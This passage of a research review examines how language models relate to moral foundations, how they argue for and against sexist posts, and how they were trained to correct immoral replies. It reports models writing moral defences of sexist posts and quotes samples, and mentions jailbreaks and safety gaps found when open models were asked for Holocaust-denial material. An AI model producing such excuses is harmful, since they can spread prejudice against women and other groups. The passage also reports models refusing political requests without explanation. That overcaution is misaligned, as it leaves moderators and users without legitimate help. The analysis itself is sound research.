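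The table shows how much further right or more authoritarian the average model was when it accepted a foundation than when it rejected it. In the last column, the model played a political strategist choosing answers to attract a voter with those moral views.

| Foundation | Economic shift | Social shift | Social shift as a strategist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8 | −3.7 | −5.3 |
| Fairness | −6.5 | −3.9 | −5.6 |
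| Loyalty | 1.8 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Authority | 2.9 | 6.8 | 9.3 |
| Purity | 0.6 | 4.8 | 7.1 |

The directions of the shifts match what psychologists have found in people, where the binding foundations are associated with conservatism. But the sizes of the shifts depend heavily on the role. The same answers about authority moved the models by 6.8 points when they answered for themselves and by 9.3 when they played a strategist, which supports the objection that models' answers are unstable.

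The models may also exaggerate the link between morality and politics. Yuan, Ma and colleagues compared them with people on utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one with the best overall consequences, but not on the five foundations. People who mostly gave utilitarian answers were 0.8 points further right on economics than people who mostly didn't, while the difference for the models was 2.4 points. On the social scale, the difference was about 1.9 points for people and 2.0 for models. However, larger shifts were to be expected in the models because they had to accept or reject every utilitarian answer, which is more extreme than most people's views.

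### Changing one foundation at a time

These experiments leave a gap where moral foundations and offence should meet:

| What the researchers changed | What they measured | Newest model named |
|---|---|---|
| Personality type | Hate speech judgements | Falcon3-Mamba (2024) |
| Demographic group | Hate speech judgements | Qwen 3 (2025) |
| Political ideology | Hate speech judgements | Qwen2.5 (2024) |
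| Moral foundation, in the prompt | Political position | GPT-5.2 (2025) |
| Moral foundation, inside the model | Moral and political questionnaires | Qwen3 (2025) |

These models all predate 2026. Newer models may imitate people better, but that would not show that a moral profile explains their ratings.

Researchers could test this with existing methods by steering a model towards purity, confirming that its purity score rises, and having it rate the D3code comments from the 21-country study. If purity matters as the theory suggests, the model's rating of the remark about the holy book should rise more than its rating of an insult about someone's driving. Steering the same model in a random direction would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

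The 21-country data can also help show whether changes in a model's ratings are realistic in size. Among people from the same country, those who scored two points higher on purity gave ratings only about 0.1 points higher on average. If the same two-point increase raised a model's ratings by a whole point, its moral profile would influence how it judges offence far more than it seems to in people.

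## The moral reasons language models give for and against offensive posts

Language models can explain why a post offends some readers and not others, which a rating doesn't do, and they can argue for either side. In the main study of such explanations, eight models used moral arguments to criticize and defend sexist posts, often drawing on different foundations for each side. This is good evidence that the models can reproduce how people argue, but not that they hold any of these values. Other researchers have trained models to judge a reply by its moral foundations and then rewrite it. These models correct most biased replies, though it is unclear how much the foundations contribute.

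### Arguing both sides of a sexist post

Guo and colleagues used the 2,140 implicitly sexist EDOS posts, which annotators had often disagreed about. They told each model to use the six moral foundations to write one argument that a post was sexist and another that it was not. They then used a program to count the names of the foundations in the arguments.

All eight models wrote the defences, even for posts they had classified as sexist. A ninth model, Claude 2, declined.

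GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Zephyr criticized the posts mostly by citing care and equality, and defended them by citing proportionality, loyalty and authority. For example, GPT-3.5 cited loyalty and authority to defend one post because it expressed "a desire to protect and assert dominance within a consensual relationship". Guo and colleagues see this pattern as the familiar divide between progressive and traditional values. Proportionality fits that divide less well than the other foundations, since liberals value merit too.

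The arguments also varied with the type of post. When a post supported the mistreatment of women, GPT-3.5 usually criticized it as a violation of equality and defended it by appealing to proportionality, as if the women had earned the mistreatment. Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Zephyr sometimes appealed to equality in the defence as well. One post complained that women, as 51% of the population, are allowed to hate the other 49%. LLaMA-2 defended it by saying that both genders have an equal right to express their opinions. Falcon, WizardLM and GPT4ALL-j, which were worse at detecting sexism, tended to repeat the same arguments for every type of post.

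Guo and colleagues conclude that models which detect sexism well tend to use different foundations to criticize posts than to defend them. Mistral, the best detector of the eight, is an exception, since it used authority for both. Its criticisms were that posts ignored a woman's authority over her own life, and its defenses were that the writer had authority over his own decisions. This personal autonomy is nearly the opposite of the deference that the theory calls authority. Falcon used care for both sides, perhaps because the word "care" is so common in its training data.

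### How good the arguments were

Human raters judged whether each argument was comprehensible, relevant to the post, and helpful for understanding why the post was or wasn't sexist. The table shows the average of the published figures across the eight models.

| Share of arguments rated | Criticizing the post | Defending the post |
|---|---|---|
| Very comprehensible | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Very relevant | 86.5% | 84.8% |
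| Very helpful | 56.6% | 54.6% |
| At least somewhat helpful | 84.8% | 87.0% |

The defences were almost as good as the criticisms by these standards. GPT-3.5's defences were better than its criticisms, with 65% of the defences and 52% of the criticisms rated very helpful.

GPT-4 also rated the arguments and gave every model's defences lower scores than that model's criticisms for both comprehensibility and relevance. The human ratings don't show such a consistent difference, since people found the defences relevant more often than the criticisms for four of the eight models.

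Safety training alone doesn't seem to explain GPT-4's lower scores for the defences of sexist posts. Guo and colleagues checked this by having models argue both sides of posts that were not sexist, and the models still made the better case for calling the posts sexist. It seems to be easier to say what is wrong with a sentence than to explain why nothing is wrong with it.

Some defences were plainly bad. LLaMA-2's defence of a post that called women "accessories" was that the post recognized their worth as human beings. GPT-3.5's defence of a post accusing feminists of spreading hate appealed to authority and loyalty, though neither has a clear connection to it.

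### Knowing an argument and holding a value

When a model labels a post sexist and then argues that it isn't, at least one of those outputs doesn't reflect a settled opinion. The model is following its instructions. Its arguments therefore reveal less about its values than its questionnaire answers do, and those answers already don't reliably predict how it judges posts.

Guo and colleagues claim more modestly that models can mirror social norms. Their evidence is that the models' choices match what Moral Foundations Theory predicts about liberals and conservatives. However, the training data of large models almost certainly include descriptions of the theory. A model could have learned from a textbook that conservatives value loyalty and authority, then applied this to the post without drawing on anything that defenders of such posts have written.

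The task may also have produced part of the pattern. A post that demeans women most obviously violates care and equality, so a critic would naturally choose one of these. Someone who has to defend the same post using one of six foundations will probably choose from the other four. The result would be much the same whether or not real defenders think in terms of loyalty or proportionality.

Counting names also treats every use of a word alike. Mistral's appeals to a woman's authority over her own life and another model's appeals to male authority both count as "authority", although they support opposite views. Human coders could separate these meanings. They could also code arguments that models give when the prompt doesn't mention the theory, to see whether the same foundations still appear.

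The most useful comparison would be between the models' reasons and those given by readers who don't find a post sexist. Without it, the models' arguments are plausible guesses about what divides readers.

### Training a model to correct a reply

The models in that study received no special training in moral argument. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors* (Chen, Zi and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, to find what is morally wrong with a reply and then rewrite it. Its six foundations come from the older list, which includes liberty as the sixth and treats fairness as a single foundation.

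Their longer method has five steps. One of their examples is about Steven and Margaret, who both get difficult maths questions in an interview for an engineering job. To the question of who is bad at maths, the reply is "Margaret". A diagnosis could go like this:

1. **Action:** the reply calls Margaret bad at maths without any evidence.
2. **Consequence:** it reinforces a stereotype about women and could cost her the job.
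3. **Foundation:** this concerns fairness.
4. **Judgement:** the reply violates fairness, so the verdict is "disagree".
5. **Correction:** remove the claim and answer that there isn't enough information.

To create training examples, the researchers started with an existing collection of replies that people had annotated with the relevant moral foundations, the verdict and a better reply. They had DeepSeek, a larger language model, write the reasoning that connects these annotations. The small models then learned to produce the reasoning and the better reply.

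A shorter method, meant for openly toxic replies, involves only identifying any problematic words, such as insults or threats, and working out how to remove them. It doesn't mention moral foundations. *Moral Awareness in Language Models*, a public demonstration of what appears to be the same project, combines elements of both methods, identifying the problematic words and the violated foundations before giving a revised reply.

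### Results for biased and harmful replies

Chen and colleagues tested the models on biased replies using questions about gender, nationality and disability. Half of the original replies were biased. The table shows the range of accuracy across the three subjects, as judged by DeepSeek.

| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps, with moral foundations | 0.91–0.94 | 0.91–0.95 |
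| Short method, without foundations | 0.85–0.89 | 0.77–0.89 |
| Corrected replies without any reasoning | 0.40–0.49 | 0.77–0.85 |
| General step-by-step reasoning | 0.38–0.45 | 0.45–0.47 |

The five-step method did best, but some of the methods it was compared with were very weak. If the accuracy covers all the replies, a program that left every reply unchanged would score 0.50, because half were already unbiased. General step-by-step reasoning scored below 0.50 with both models.

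The short method is a stronger competitor. It uses no moral theory and still reached 0.85 or more with the smaller model. The two methods also learned from different collections of text, so the gap between them may not come from the moral reasoning. The fairest comparison in the table is probably with the larger model trained on corrected replies without reasoning, which the five steps improved on by 8 to 14 percentage points.

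This advantage disappeared in another test of replies to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. Both kinds of training gave the larger model an accuracy of 0.883. Combining the five-step and short methods raised its accuracy to 0.905.

For openly toxic replies, the short method worked best. The larger model's rewritten replies had an average Perspective API toxicity score of 0.037 with the short method, 0.039 with general step-by-step reasoning and 0.045 with the five-step method. The original replies all scored above 0.8. A difference of 0.002 hardly matters in practice, but three human annotators compared 300 pairs of rewritten replies and preferred the short method to general step-by-step reasoning 64% of the time.

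### What the foundations contribute

The five-step method covers actions, consequences and foundations together, so its success could come from any of these. Chen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the foundations by replacing the model's predicted foundations with the correct ones, which raised its score for moral judgement from 0.656 to 0.676. They take this as evidence that the diagnosis uses the foundations. The increase is small, though, which could mean either that the foundations barely affect the model's judgements or that most of the predicted foundations were already correct. Training a model on the same steps without the question about foundations would be more informative.

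A second experiment gives clearer evidence that the model uses the immoral actions it identifies to decide what to change in a reply, whether or not the foundations helped it identify them. When the researchers replaced those actions with random ones, the rewritten replies stayed closer to the original immoral content, with an average similarity of 0.715 instead of 0.660.

The researchers' definition of a good correction also carries some risks. The short method lists "identity-related information" among the problematic cues, along with insults and threats. A model that learns this too well could delete a harmless mention of someone's religion or of a man's husband, much as older classifiers flag the names of groups. The researchers also used Perspective API both to select the toxic training examples and to score the results, so its annotators' judgements influence both steps.

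The toxicity and harm scores also don't measure whether a rewritten reply keeps the writer's point. If someone angrily criticizes a religious leader, replacing the criticism with a polite sentence about the weather would earn an excellent toxicity score, but it would be useless to a person who wanted to make the criticism without the insult.

### Helping moderators and answering prejudice

Arguments for both sides could help a moderator who understands only one reaction to a post like the homemaker sentence. But a model's ability to defend a post doesn't show that readers disagree about it, because the eight models in Guo and colleagues' study defended every type of post, including the one about accessories.

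The EDOS annotations could be used to test whether the arguments are informative. If the arguments reflect real disagreement, people should find the defences more convincing for posts that divided the annotators, such as many of the backhanded compliments, than for posts that all the annotators called sexist. The human ratings of helpfulness can't test this, because an argument can help a reader understand a position without making it more convincing.

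Guo and colleagues also suggest using the defences to write better replies to sexist posts. A reply to the homemaker sentence could acknowledge that raising children is valuable before objecting to the idea that it is every woman's duty. They cite earlier research in which empathetic replies helped counter sexist stereotypes, but they didn't test replies based on the models' moral arguments.

Automatic quality checks can hinder such uses. Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) argue that models commonly used to score AI-written text penalize explanations that mention stereotypes or offensive content, because developers optimize these models for a broad idea of safety. An explanation of why a post is hateful often has to name the stereotype. To improve the scoring, they created SBIC-Explain, a collection of 370,788 model-written explanations of offensive content.

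### Polished excuses and refusals

The same defences can make prejudice look respectable. Someone who wants to justify mistreating women can ask a model for dozens of moral arguments and post them without saying where they came from. Guo and colleagues warn that such arguments could strengthen sexist beliefs, especially on a large scale. They used simple prompts and expect more elaborate ones to produce more persuasive arguments, but they didn't measure whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

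Research on people gives some reason for concern about GPT-3.5's defences based on proportionality. Hoover and colleagues' participants found hateful acts against the fictional Sandirians more justified when the group seemed more immoral, and GPT-3.5's defences similarly suggest that the women deserved their treatment. The effect could be much smaller, though, because the defences are arguments about women, whom every reader already knows, rather than descriptions of an invented group.

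Claude 2's refusal to defend the posts prevents this misuse of that model, but people can choose another model. ADL, an American organization that fights antisemitism, found safety gaps in newer open models, including gpt-oss and Gemma 3, when it asked them for antisemitic material such as arguments for Holocaust denial. Some versions of open models are also deliberately uncensored. Greco, La Cava and colleagues included such versions among the 12 models in *Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, which studied how models alter the moral content of texts. Neither project repeated the comparison of arguments for and against sexist posts, so the pattern that Guo and colleagues found may not hold for newer models.

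Refusals also hinder people with good reasons to ask. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), which examined requests for political material rather than defences of sexism, found that some models refused briefly without explanation, while others cited the law, company policy or safety. Claude Opus 4, for example, warned that material criticizing a government could put people at risk. A moderator who asks for the case in favour of a post and gets an unexplained refusal can't tell whether the post is hard to defend or the developer has blocked the request.
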